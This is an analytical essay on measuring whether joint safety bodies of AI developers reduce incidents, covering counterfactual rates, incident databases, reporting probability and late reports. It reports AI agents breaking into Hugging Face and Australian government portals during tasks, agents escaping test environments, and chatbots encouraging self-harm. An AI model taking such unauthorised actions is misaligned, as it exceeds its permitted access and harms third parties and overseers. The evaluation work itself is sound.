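# How to tell whether a joint safety body of AI developers has reduced incidents

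## What would it mean for a joint safety body to have reduced AI incidents?

A joint safety body is an organisation or standing agreement through which competing developers of artificial intelligence share safety information, set common practices or arrange checks on one another. Developers that take part are members, and all others are outsiders. Four large companies founded the first such body in 2023. In the second half of 2026, after a run of security incidents involving their own systems, leading developers signed further agreements and began to plan another organisation. The hope is that members will have fewer harmful events than they would have had on their own. It is hard to tell whether they do, because success consists of events that did not happen. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of any AI safety body's effect on incidents.

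### The bodies and what they do

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft set up the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 ("frontier" models are the most capable ones at a given time). In March 2025 its member firms signed a voluntary agreement to share information about risks peculiar to such models. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, the agreement covers three categories:

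- Vulnerabilities are flaws that compromise a model's safety, security or intended function. Examples are jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to bypass its safeguards, and data poisoning, the planting of corrupt material in what a model learns from.
- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it, so members share what they know about who is attacking and by what route.
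- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, or a model's capacity to act autonomously.

Engineers can patch a vulnerability and watch for a threat, but if they learn that a rival's model has become good at hacking, they have nothing to patch. At most, they have a reason to test their own model sooner.

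OpenAI, Anthropic and Google plan to create the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. OpenAI said publicly on 15 September 2026 that a standards body was in development, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* cited unnamed people who said the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Stan (2026) writes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies are modelling it on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for US brokerage firms. They had first wanted federal oversight, but gave that up when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration.

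*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's Chinese account of the same report, has the fullest list of intended tasks. The Authority would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, spell out how companies should carry out their existing voluntary commitments, and accredit auditors. In September, the working group had not settled who could join or whether the Authority would run tests itself, and Meta and many developers of open models were not expected in the first round of assessments. No established news outlet seems to have reported a launch by early December 2026, so the Authority is best treated as a plan, with no conduct to evaluate yet.

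The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 is an agreement with no organisation behind it. President Trump signed it with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia, and with Greg Brockman for OpenAI. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes at length the four layers of control that each company promises. The company will monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use; have an internal team ensure that this monitoring works; have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess it too; and send the reports to an independent committee of its board. A company could do all of this without the others, but the signatories also promise to meet regularly and work out updated standards as models advance. The White House announced no means of enforcement, and "morally binding"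 is Trump's own description, as Duball points out in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

The companies' deadlines were set out on 3 December, when officials met them again (with SpaceX listed in place of xAI), according to a White House statement carried by CNA. By 31 December 2026 the companies are to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they "will aim" to have had the board committee meet to review compliance. The deadline for minimum standards is therefore four months after the signing, so measuring the Accord's influence from September would include months in which perhaps nothing had changed.

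The *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026) is the loosest of all. French President Emmanuel Macron's office published it on 9 November 2026. It commits governments and companies to information sharing, reporting and early warning. It refers to "material precursor signals of serious harm" as well as serious incidents. The signatories did not commit to a standing organisation, and only saw value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The French group CeSIA complained that the call lacks teeth, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

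Published counts of the signatories differ. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The Canadian technology site BetaKit counted six governments and ten companies, and noted that Google, Meta and the governments of the United States and China had not signed. The call remains open to new endorsements, so a researcher who wants to sort developers into members and outsiders will need a dated list.

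Anthropic and OpenAI are in all four of these arrangements, and Google is in all but the Paris Call. This overlap makes it harder to tell what any one arrangement has achieved.

### From a shared warning to a prevented harm

Suppose one company finds a prompt that gets its model to help make a pathogen, and shares the prompt with the other members through the Forum. Sharing it prevents harm only if several other things happen. Engineers at a second company have to read the report, try the prompt on their own model and find that it works there too. Then they have to retrain the model, add a filter or watch for accounts that send such prompts. That change has to stop someone who would otherwise have got the model's help and gone on to cause harm. Such harm is far from certain, since most people who jailbreak a model never build anything.

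So sharing information reduces harm if the information is new to the company receiving it, the company changes its practice as a result, and that change leads to fewer incidents and so to less harm. Any of these steps can fail. The second company may have known the prompt already, or its model may be immune to it. Its engineers may have more urgent work. Attackers who find one prompt blocked may use another.

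Because the losses multiply, the number of items shared is a poor guide to the number of incidents prevented. If half the items are news to the recipient, half of those lead to a change, and one change in ten closes a route that somebody would have used to cause one incident, then 200 shared items prevent

200 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 5 incidents.

With one change in a hundred instead of one in ten, the same 200 items prevent one incident every two such batches. (The figures are invented. Nobody outside the companies seems to know the real ones, and quite possibly nobody inside them does either.)

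A standard for testing before release prevents an incident only if some company tests differently because of it, finds a flaw, and fixes the flaw or holds the model back. But companies that write a standard together may well write down what they already do. The standard then changes nothing at those companies, however strictly they follow it, and any benefit would have to come from firms with weaker practices that join later.

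An early warning sent after an attack has begun can't prevent that incident, but it may limit the damage and help protect the next target. The signatories in Paris had this partly in mind when they wrote of rapid alerts that would limit the consequences of emerging threats. An evaluator who only counted incidents could miss most of what an alert system does.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026, which covers its first year of sharing, is firm only about the first link in this chain. It states that member firms "have successfully shared" the information that the agreement covers, including collections of jailbreaks. The Forum also used the agreement to develop documents on emerging practice and test datasets, for prompts that could serve either a harmless or a harmful purpose in biology or cyber security. On the later links, the update states only that the shared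 information "has supported firms' efforts to improve the safety and security" of their models, which describes efforts rather than results. The Forum doesn't give the number of items shared, name any practice that a company changed, or provide figures on incidents.

Some of this reticence is reasonable. A public list of recently patched holes would help attackers, who could try the same holes at companies slower to patch. The Forum also has to consider trade secrets and competition law. It would reveal much less by publishing totals, such as how many items members shared in a year, how many were new to at least one recipient, and how many led to a change within about a month. An outsider could then judge whether members were sharing new information and acting on it, though not whether this reduced incidents.

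The Accord's milestones are changes in company practice: an internal team, a hired auditor and a minimum standard for controls. By February 2027, it should be possible to check whether each signatory has made these changes. That would establish compliance, but a company could meet every deadline and still have as many incidents as before, either because the controls miss the behaviour that matters or because the company already had equivalent controls.

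李 relays a more cynical view from one person who had taken part in the Forum's work. That person doubted that organisations of this kind solve the problem, and said that companies and policymakers sometimes set up a new institution as their response to public worry about a risk. This claim can be tested. If it is right, the chain should break early, with plenty of meetings and documents but little change in what engineers do.

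### Incidents, near misses and rates

An incident here is an event in which the development or use of an AI system led to harm, a security breach or unauthorised action, though the exact boundary depends on the data source. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but caused no harm. For example, if an AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks on its own with software tools) tries to leave its test environment and a firewall stops it, that is a near miss. If the agent gets out and logs in to a stranger's server, that is an incident, even if it does nothing further there, because nobody had authorised it to enter.

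A vulnerability is a weakness that may go unused for years, rather than an event like an incident or a near miss. After an OpenAI agent got into a government health website, an Australian government review listed the three separately when it recommended exploring protections to support the reporting of incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The distinction matters for judging a joint body because the Forum deals largely in vulnerabilities and threats. If members start to share more of these, the body is doing its job, and it would be wrong to count the increase as a decline in safety.

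A count of incidents means little without some idea of exposure, which is the amount of opportunity for an incident to occur. The incident rate is the number of incidents divided by exposure. For a chatbot, the natural unit of exposure might be conversations. For agents it might be agent-hours, where one agent-hour is one agent working for an hour, and for events inside a laboratory it might be test runs. The unit has to measure opportunities for the kind of incident being counted. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source models and code, during a safety test. Dividing that event by the number of conversations customers had with ChatGPT would give a tiny, meaningless number, because those conversations could not have led to the break-in.

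The companies' customers and neighbours ultimately care about harm, which even a well-measured incident rate can misrepresent. If ten trivial breaches and one disaster count as eleven incidents, a body that prevented only the disaster would have lowered the rate by just one eleventh, despite preventing most of the harm.

### The rate without the body

To say that a joint safety body reduced incidents is to compare two rates. One is the rate that members actually had. The other is the counterfactual: the rate they would have had over the same period if the body had not existed. The effect on members is the difference,

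effect on members = actual incident rate − incident rate without the body.

A negative result means that the body prevented incidents, and multiplying the size of the result by the members' exposure gives the number prevented. A result of zero means that the body made no difference. A positive result means that it increased incidents, which could happen if a shared collection of working jailbreaks leaked, or if a company trusted a common standard and checked its own systems less carefully.

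Two hypothetical cases show how much the body's effect can differ from what people observe. In both, members have 40 incidents in 10 million agent-hours in the year before the body starts, a rate of 4 per million. Both also make the generous assumption that every incident comes to light.

In the first case, agents become more capable and customers use them twice as much. A year later, members have 100 incidents in 20 million agent-hours, or 5 per million. The number of incidents has more than doubled and the rate has risen by a quarter. The body still prevented incidents, because without the warnings that members exchanged there would have been 120, or 6 per million. Its effect is 5 − 6 = −1 per million agent-hours, or 20 incidents prevented over 20 million hours.

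In the second case, exposure doubles as before, but members have only 30 incidents, or 1.5 per million. The body can truthfully announce that incidents fell by a quarter and the rate by more than 60%. But each company had cut its test agents off from the open internet on its own initiative after a bad summer, and none used anything the body circulated. There would also have been 30 incidents without the body, so its effect on the rate is 1.5 − 1.5 = 0.

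All the work in these examples is done by a number I made up.

In real life nobody can look up the 120 or the second 30, because a company either took part in the body during 2027 or it didn't, and the other version of its year never took place. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Better records don't solve it, because they improve only the measurement of the actual rate. The rate that would have occurred otherwise has to be estimated from a substitute, such as the members' own past or the experience of companies that stayed out, and the estimate is only as good as the case for that substitute.

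An evaluator also has to define what "without the body" means. If the Forum had never existed, security staff at rival companies would presumably still have known one another and sent the occasional warning. It is fair to compare the Forum with that informal contact, which is a harder standard to beat than no contact at all. Because Anthropic and OpenAI belong to several arrangements, the evaluator also has to decide whether the Accord would still exist in the scenario without the Forum.

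### Attribution and contribution

People who ask whether a joint safety body "worked" may be asking about attribution or contribution. Attribution is how much of a change the body caused. Suppose its members' incident rate falls from 4 to 3 per million agent-hours, and would have fallen to 3.2 without the body. The body then caused 0.2 of the drop of 1, or a fifth. Contribution is whether the body played any part in the change. Tracing one warning from the company that sent it to the engineer who acted on it and the attack that failed as a result may be enough to show this.

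Of the two, contribution is much easier to document. The Forum's sentence about supporting firms' efforts is a claim of contribution, and a few interviews with engineers could confirm it. The interviews would not show how many incidents the body prevented, or whether it also caused some.

A body can contribute to a good outcome and still have no effect on it under the formula above. The engineer's own colleagues might have found the same flaw the next morning, before any attacker did. Or a company might receive the same warning twice, through the Forum and through an alert channel set up after Paris, when either would have been enough. The attack would still fail if only one of them were removed, so each has an effect of zero, even though the attack would have succeeded with neither. An evaluator can get a sensible answer by considering what would have happened without either, but then can't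 say which of them deserves the credit.

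## How can AI incident reports be turned into a rate that can be compared?

Unlike the rate without the body, the rate that members actually had sounds like something an evaluator could look up, but nobody sees every incident. What people see is a count of the incidents that somebody noticed, wrote down and passed on. That count is the product of three quantities:

recorded count = exposure × incidents per unit of exposure × reporting probability.

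The number of incidents added to a database equals the hours that AI agents work, multiplied by the incident rate and by the reporting probability, which is the chance that an incident appears in the data. Suppose a company's agents work 10 million hours in a year and cause 4 incidents per million hours, and half of those incidents reach a database. The database gains 10 × 4 × 0.5 = 20 entries. It would gain 40 if the agents worked twice as long, if they caused incidents at twice the rate, or if every incident were reported, so the total alone doesn't show which of these changed.

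To compare two years, divide the later count by the earlier one:

ratio of counts = ratio of exposures × ratio of incident rates × ratio of reporting probabilities.

If the reporting probability stays the same between two periods, its ratio is 1 and it drops out of the comparison. A database that consistently records a tenth of all incidents can therefore still measure a trend, though with more noise than a complete one. The method fails when the reporting probability changes, and a joint safety body is quite likely to change it.

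### What the databases count

The two best-known public databases both start from news stories. Volunteers send articles to the AI Incident Database, and its editors sort them into incidents, which here include events that nearly caused harm. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. It uses a language model to sort clusters of articles from a news service into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and irrelevant material. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) found 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database, and 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the OECD's monitor. Stanford University's AI Index, which journalists often quote, has taken its yearly incident totals from the AI Incident Database, so it isn't a third independent count.

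The OECD total is six times the AI Incident Database's, mainly because the two collect reports differently. The OECD's software processes articles in four-day windows, so one death can produce several entries if a lawsuit or feature article follows later. The AI Incident Database relies on people to submit reports. Of its 5,866 submissions, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors, or about 40 each. If a few of the most active contributors stopped, the yearly total would fall without any change in AI.

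Entries also differ in how much harm they cover. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024, covering two cases, and twelve for 2025, covering between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Nearly all of the increase in cases came from two entries about broad patterns, one of them based on an OpenAI statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts. The same search of the OECD monitor returned 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and articles about general patterns, one incident remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

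Even a well-edited press database may follow real events poorly. Self-driving cars allow a rare check, because California obliges companies that test them on public roads to report collisions within ten days and to state how many miles they drove. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, compared those reports with the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The database never held more than 4 incidents in a month, while the state received as many as 22 collision reports. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.123, where 1 would mean that they moved in step and 0 that they had no linear relationship. Allowing for press delays of up to six months raised it only to 0.199. (The paper gives the overlap as 85 months, but those dates span 74, so the decimals deserve little weight.)

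According to Mengesha and colleagues, before an incident enters a database, somebody must detect the harm, recognise that AI caused it, keep a record and tell someone. The database must then pick up the report, and the event must fit its definition. If 70% of cases passed each of these six steps, only about 12% would be recorded (0.7⁶ ≈ 0.118). A shocking chatbot answer to an articulate American teenager is far more likely to be recorded than a credit-scoring model that quietly penalises certain postcodes in a country where few journalists write in English.

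### An estimate that includes exposure

Mengesha and colleagues designed a method for data this poor. An analyst first writes a question that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which event counts as the harm, and the period covered. In their main example, each unit of exposure is a conversation in which a person in the United States seeks support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. A conversation counts as a harm if the chatbot encourages those thoughts or fails to discourage them. The periods are the calendar years 2024 and 2025.

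The analyst then estimates harm and exposure in each period from the best evidence available. The best source is an authoritative register, such as compulsory crash reports, followed by an estimate pieced together from partial sources, and then expert judgement. If the experts' plausible range spans more than a factor of a hundred, or they can't agree, the analyst gives no estimate.

No register of harmful chatbot conversations exists, so the researchers estimated how many there were. OpenAI had reported that 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations that include explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. The researchers applied that share to all American chatbot users, whom they put at about 34 million a week in January 2024 and 243 million by December 2025. This gave roughly 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. From OpenAI's tests of its own models, they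 estimated that about 60% of responses in such conversations were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% for the rest of the year. Adding up the months gave 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

Harm rose by two thirds while exposure tripled. Harm per unit of exposure was therefore

2024: 2.4 ÷ 4 = 0.60

2025: 4 ÷ 12 = 0.33

and the ratio of the second to the first is about 0.56, a fall of some 44%. The paper reaches the same conclusion but prints the sum upside down, as 3/1.7 = 0.55. Three divided by 1.7 is 1.76, which would mean that conversations had become much more dangerous. The correct order is the growth in harm divided by the growth in exposure, 1.7/3.

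The method labels this combination of rising exposure and falling harm per exposure "Mitigating". If both rise, the label is "Escalating". If exposure falls, the label is "Concentrating" when harm per exposure rises and "Receding" when it falls.

The 44% fall rests on less evidence than the number of sources suggests. The researchers calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of undesirable responses, so dividing harm by exposure returns that share. The estimates of user numbers affect the result only by giving more weight to the busier months of late 2025. The remaining evidence is OpenAI's measurement of its own models on conversations it had chosen as challenging. The researchers applied that measurement to every rival chatbot. If Google's or Character.AI's models improved less than OpenAI's, the true fall was smaller.

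Mengesha and colleagues assigned an uncertainty factor of 2 to each harm estimate, meaning that the true figure probably lies between half and double the estimate, and a factor of 1.5 to each exposure estimate. They then drew random values from those ranges many times and classified each draw. This gave a weight of 58.6% to Mitigating, 31.6% to unclassifiable and 9.8% to Escalating. The same factors imply a 95% range for the ratio of about 0.18 to 1.7, so harm per conversation may have fallen by about four fifths or risen by about 70%. If a joint body cut the rate by a fifth, the change would not be detectable in data like these.

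Better records narrow the range considerably. For self-driving cars, the researchers could use compulsory federal reports, which listed 537 crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Estimated mileage rose from 57 million to 187 million, so the crash rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles. The proportional fall was almost the same as in the self-harm case, but here the weight on Mitigating was 91%.

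Three other cases defeated the method:

- For AI-assisted cyberattacks on large financial firms, Verizon's yearly reports listed 117 breaches in the first period and 50 in the second. Over the same time, breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300, and most of the sector's entries didn't record the size of the firm. The researchers put the apparent improvement down to noise and to changes in which organisations gave Verizon data. Nobody knows how many attacks failed.
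- For wrongful arrests after a mistaken face match, they found a handful of documented cases a year and no national count of how often state and local police run searches.
- For investment scams that use deepfakes, complaints to the FBI about investment fraud of all kinds rose by about half. The number of attempts probably rose too, perhaps faster, but no source measures it.

Two of these three harms are deliberate. Attackers don't report their attempts, so the total number of attempts, which a rate would need as its denominator, is unknown. This is a particular problem for the Frontier Model Forum, because the jailbreaks and threats its members share mostly involve people trying to cause harm. A rate is easier to calculate, in principle, for accidents involving a company's own agents, because the company knows how many hours its agents ran.

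### Phases borrowed from public health

Health agencies rarely know the true number of infections, so they place an outbreak in a phase and base their response on it. Abraham and colleagues apply this approach to AI incidents, defining six phases for a type of incident: no evidenced occurrence, rare occurrence, rapid expansion without mitigation, endemic and unmitigated, endemic and mitigated, and rare and mitigated. "Endemic" means that incidents have settled at a persistent level. Before assigning a phase, the analyst corrects the counts for late reports, divides them by a measure of exposure, and adjusts for media attention, measured by Google searches.

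That last adjustment could hide a real change in the danger. People search for "deepfake" more often when the press covers deepfakes more, but also when there are more deepfakes. A statistical model that subtracts everything associated with searches may therefore subtract part of the real change too.

The researchers assigned phases to self-driving cars twice, once from the press database and once from California's collision reports. The two sets of phases matched in 15.3% of months, against 9.7% expected by chance. They concluded that a panel of experts should assign the phases, because statistics alone could not. In their demonstration of how experts might reason, they assumed that companies rarely make their cars less safe, so that mileage explains most of the change in incidents. That assumption is reasonable for spotting a new deployment but not for judging a safety body, because the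 evaluator is trying to find out how risk per mile has changed.

The deepfake case shows that the same months can be labelled either "mitigated" or "unmitigated". From March 2022 the adjusted series stays above its earlier level for 43 months. Under the six-phase rules, those months count as endemic and mitigated. The researchers called them "unmitigated" in the main text because no outside intervention had been shown to reduce the risk at a structural level. They explain this choice, and it may well be right, but a safety body looking for credit would have an incentive to choose "mitigated".

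The ratio from Mengesha and colleagues is more useful than a phase for judging a joint body, because an incident type can stay in the endemic phase while its rate falls by 20%. The correction for late reports is still worth using.

### When the body changes what gets reported

Suppose members have 100 incidents in the year before a body starts, and half of them reach the public record. The body persuades members to fix some problems and to be more candid. A year later, with the same exposure, they have 80 incidents and three quarters reach the record. Incidents have fallen by 20%, but recorded incidents have risen by 20%, from 50 to 60, because the share recorded is 1.5 times what it was (0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2).

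The split between severe and minor incidents might look like this (all the figures are invented):

| | Year before the body | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Severe incidents that happened | 10 | 8 |
| Severe incidents on record | 10 | 8 |
| Minor incidents that happened | 90 | 72 |
| Minor incidents on record | 40 | 52 |
| All incidents that happened | 100 | 80 |
| All incidents on record | 50 | 60 |

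The error can also make the body look more effective than it is. If members start telling one another in confidence what they used to tell the public, the reporting probability might drop from 50% to 40%. With 100 incidents in both years, the number recorded would fall 20%, from 50 to 40.

The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would write rules for how developers report incidents, so it is intended to change the probability that an incident gets reported. The change could be large, because public databases contain few of the incidents that companies detect themselves. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) examined 480 entries in the AI Incident Database from 2020 to 2026 and found that internal monitoring had detected only 24 of them. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and lawsuits accounted for the other 456. The paper acknowledges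 that the database probably misses incidents that companies detect and resolve before they become public. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of faults in generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3% of incidents, which leaves more than 60% to automated monitors. Cloud faults differ from most entries in a public database, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, if members published even a modest share of what their monitors detect, the public count could multiply.

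Searching harder raises the number of known incidents, just as reporting more does. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI was searching about 50 petabytes of records of its models' behaviour, using about 7,000 dedicated processors at a cost of over $500,000 a day, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. It had told more than 100 organisations about security incidents that involved its agents. A developer that searched less would find fewer incidents, so a ranking of companies by known incidents would partly reflect how hard each had looked.

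Adopting a shared definition can also change the count. Sidhu and colleagues list questions that existing definitions leave open, including where a near miss ends and an incident begins, and whether the same failure in several places counts once or many times. For example, OpenAI's agents accessed data within at least five Australian government websites, which could be counted as one incident with five victims or as five incidents. If a new standard switched from one convention to the other, the count for this case would change fivefold. An evaluator therefore has to recount the earlier years under the new convention or keep using the old one.

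### Ways round a changing reporting probability

An evaluator can count only the incidents that victims, journalists or outside researchers discovered, so that the count doesn't rise just because members promise to disclose more. This count misses any incident that outsiders don't discover. For example, Australian security agencies had not detected the OpenAI agent that broke into a government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the break-in might have stayed undiscovered if the company hadn't emailed the agency concerned.

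Counting severe and minor incidents separately helps because severe ones are harder to hide. In the table above, recorded severe incidents fall from 10 to 8, matching the true fall of 20%, while recorded minor incidents rise from 40 to 52 only because reporting became more candid. A rise confined to minor incidents suggests better reporting. However, each count then includes fewer events, so chance affects it more.

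The evaluator has to set the severity criteria in advance and ignore publicity. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at first rated the break-in as low-impact because the portal held aggregate statistics and no patient records. Nine days later, the prime minister expressed Australia's "extreme concern" to the head of OpenAI. Both reactions are defensible, but a database that graded severity by publicity would have moved the event up several bands for reasons unrelated to harm.

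A more direct remedy is to audit the logs. An independent reviewer takes random samples of agent activity from before and after the body started and searches both with the same tools. The reviewer knows the exposure, and the chance of detection should be about the same in both periods, provided that the companies kept the older logs and the tools detect incidents equally well in both. The samples have to be large. At 4 incidents per million agent-hours, a reviewer would expect to find 0.04 incidents in 10,000 hours and would need 5 million hours to find about 20. No team of people can read that much, so the search has to be mostly automatic, with people checking what it flags.

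Standardised tests avoid the problem of exposure because the tester sets the number of runs. A government tester such as the UK's AI Security Institute, or a private one, could give each new model the same tasks in the same simulated network and count the runs in which it exceeds its permissions. If that happened in 12 of 120 runs, the rate would be 10%, with a margin of error from about 6% to 17%. Repeating the test on members' and non-members' models would give figures that don't depend on how companies report incidents.

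A test measures how a model behaves under test, but incidents also depend on what customers ask for, what access they grant and whether anyone is watching. A body might cut incidents by getting members to isolate their agents from the internet, which wouldn't change the model's test score. Developers can also raise scores by training models on tasks that resemble a familiar test. Test results are best read alongside real incidents, as a measure of one cause among several.

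The last remedy estimates the missing incidents from the overlap between two lists. Ecologists use it to count animals, and epidemiologists to count cases of disease that no register holds. They call it capture-recapture. Suppose one list has 60 incidents, another has 40, and 20 appear on both. The first list contains 20 of the 40 on the second, so it seems to catch about half of what happens. If its 60 incidents are half, then about 120 happened:

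60 × 40 ÷ 20 = 120.

The two lists together name 60 + 40 − 20 = 80 different incidents, so about 40 of the estimated 120 appear on neither. Repeating the calculation for each year gives an estimate of that year's reporting probability, the unknown that made reports hard to compare across years.

The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that an incident's presence on one makes it neither more nor less likely to appear on the other. The two public databases are far from independent. Both draw on news reports, and Mengesha and colleagues think that their sources probably overlap substantially. A famous incident will be on both lists and an obscure one on neither, so the overlap is too large and the estimate too low. In an extreme case, if companies had settled 80 further incidents so quietly that neither list could have included them, the true total would be 200, but the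 formula would still give 120.

Matching errors also distort the estimate. If ten of the shared incidents have different titles in the two databases and the analyst fails to match them, the overlap shrinks to 10 and the estimate doubles to 240. This is a practical concern because the OECD monitor contains duplicate entries.

A more promising pair would be the incidents that companies report in confidence and those that the owners of affected systems find on their own. But a company's warning often prompts the owner to look, as in Australia, so the evaluator would have to record who found each incident first.

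### What the law requires companies to report

A law can require members and outsiders to report incidents under the same definition and deadline, but reporting duties differ between laws. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both cover developers of "frontier" models, defined by the amount of computing power used to train them. The European Union's AI Act has separate duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in medicine or hiring, and for the most powerful general-purpose models. Sidhu and colleagues set out the definitions side by side, and National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes the duties in New York.

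| | What triggers a report | Deadline | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No individual reports; a yearly anonymised summary from 2027 |
| New York (RAISE Act) | The same definition as California's | 72 hours, or 24 hours in some cases | No individual reports; a yearly public summary |
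| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A "serious incident" | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, otherwise 15 | No duty to publish the reports |

The definitions are narrow. In California, a critical safety incident is one of four things: unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that leads to death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control that causes death or injury; or a model deceiving its own developer, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk has a high threshold, which in New York is a contribution to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people, or to over a billion dollars of damage, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). In the EU, serious incidents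 include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

None of these definitions, read literally, seems to cover the Medicare break-in. Nobody was hurt, the portal held no personal records, and it was hardly critical infrastructure. An evaluator who relied only on the American and European registers would probably not have recorded it, even though Australia's deputy prime minister called it the first known case of an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to his government's systems. The definitions also mostly leave out near misses, although California's clause on deception can cover an event that has not yet done harm.

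The reporting laws' starting dates also complicate the comparison. The EU has required providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents since August 2025, but it has delayed its main rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest. New York's deadline falls at almost the same time as the hoped-for launch of the Standards Authority. Illinois starts a similar regime, with independent audits, at the beginning of 2027, according to The Paypers (2026). If reported incidents jump that winter, the laws alone could be the reason. The jump should at least affect both members and any outsiders covered by the same law, which can't be assumed of changes caused by a voluntary pledge.

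According to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, New York's new oversight office will produce an annual summary of the reports it receives, which may include reports from the public. A statewide total alone would be of little use for judging a joint body. To calculate an incident rate for the body's members, an evaluator would need the number of incidents by developer and some measure of exposure. The published outline of the law does not commit the office to providing either.

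The two American registers would be a poor pair for capture-recapture. Each developer's compliance department would report the same incidents to both states, so the two lists would overlap almost completely and the estimated number of missing incidents would be close to zero, even if many had gone unreported.

### Reports that arrive late

An incident can also reach the record months after it happened, and until it does, the recent past looks safer than it was. The Medicare case is unusually well documented, because the Australian government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and messages in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out the dates in Australian time:

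- On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent, which the company had asked to research medical spending, broke into the portal and retrieved public and non-public files.
- By 12 August OpenAI's security team had documented the event, after a retrospective review of its agents' runs.
- On 10 September the company emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public. Staff saw the message the next afternoon.
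- On 19 September the prime minister's office heard of it.
- On 24 September Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made it public.

The whole delay was 97 days. Up to 54 of them passed before OpenAI documented the break-in, at least 29 more before it told the victim, and the last 14 before the public knew. (Albanese gave the date of the breach as 18 July, according to WBOI's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026), but the tabled documents and other press accounts put it in June. The 84 days in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* run from 18 June, the American date, to the email.)

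ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts". Kwon later told the Australian inquiry that the company had learned to notify people even with partial information. Notifying people sooner makes earlier reports possible, but those reports contain more errors and false alarms. A database that includes them needs a way to correct or withdraw entries, and an analyst needs to know which version of the database a total came from.

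Delay also varies with the kind of incident. On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing cases in which its models had acted against its intentions, along with six reports. Cases that affect a third party go on a "Slow Track", and the Australian break-in was not among the six. If that pattern continues, incidents with outside victims will tend to become public later than those that stayed inside the company. The most recent months on record would then appear to have less severe incidents, as well as fewer of them.

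Legal deadlines may shorten these reporting delays without ending them. Services Australia is subject to a compulsory scheme for reporting breaches of personal data. It reported 165 breaches between mid-2018 and mid-2025, and took 50 days or more after discovery to report 117 of them, according to auditors' figures in iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. The Australian government now plans an AI regulator that could penalise companies for failing to notify it "rapidly" of security incidents.

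Analysts can correct for late reports if they know the usual pattern of delay. Suppose that in past years 60% of incidents had reached the database within six months. If the database shows 30 incidents for the latest half-year, the eventual total will probably be 30 ÷ 0.6 = 50. Epidemiologists call this nowcasting, and Abraham and colleagues use it in their method. In their data, reports of incidents with self-driving cars arrived 170 days late on average.

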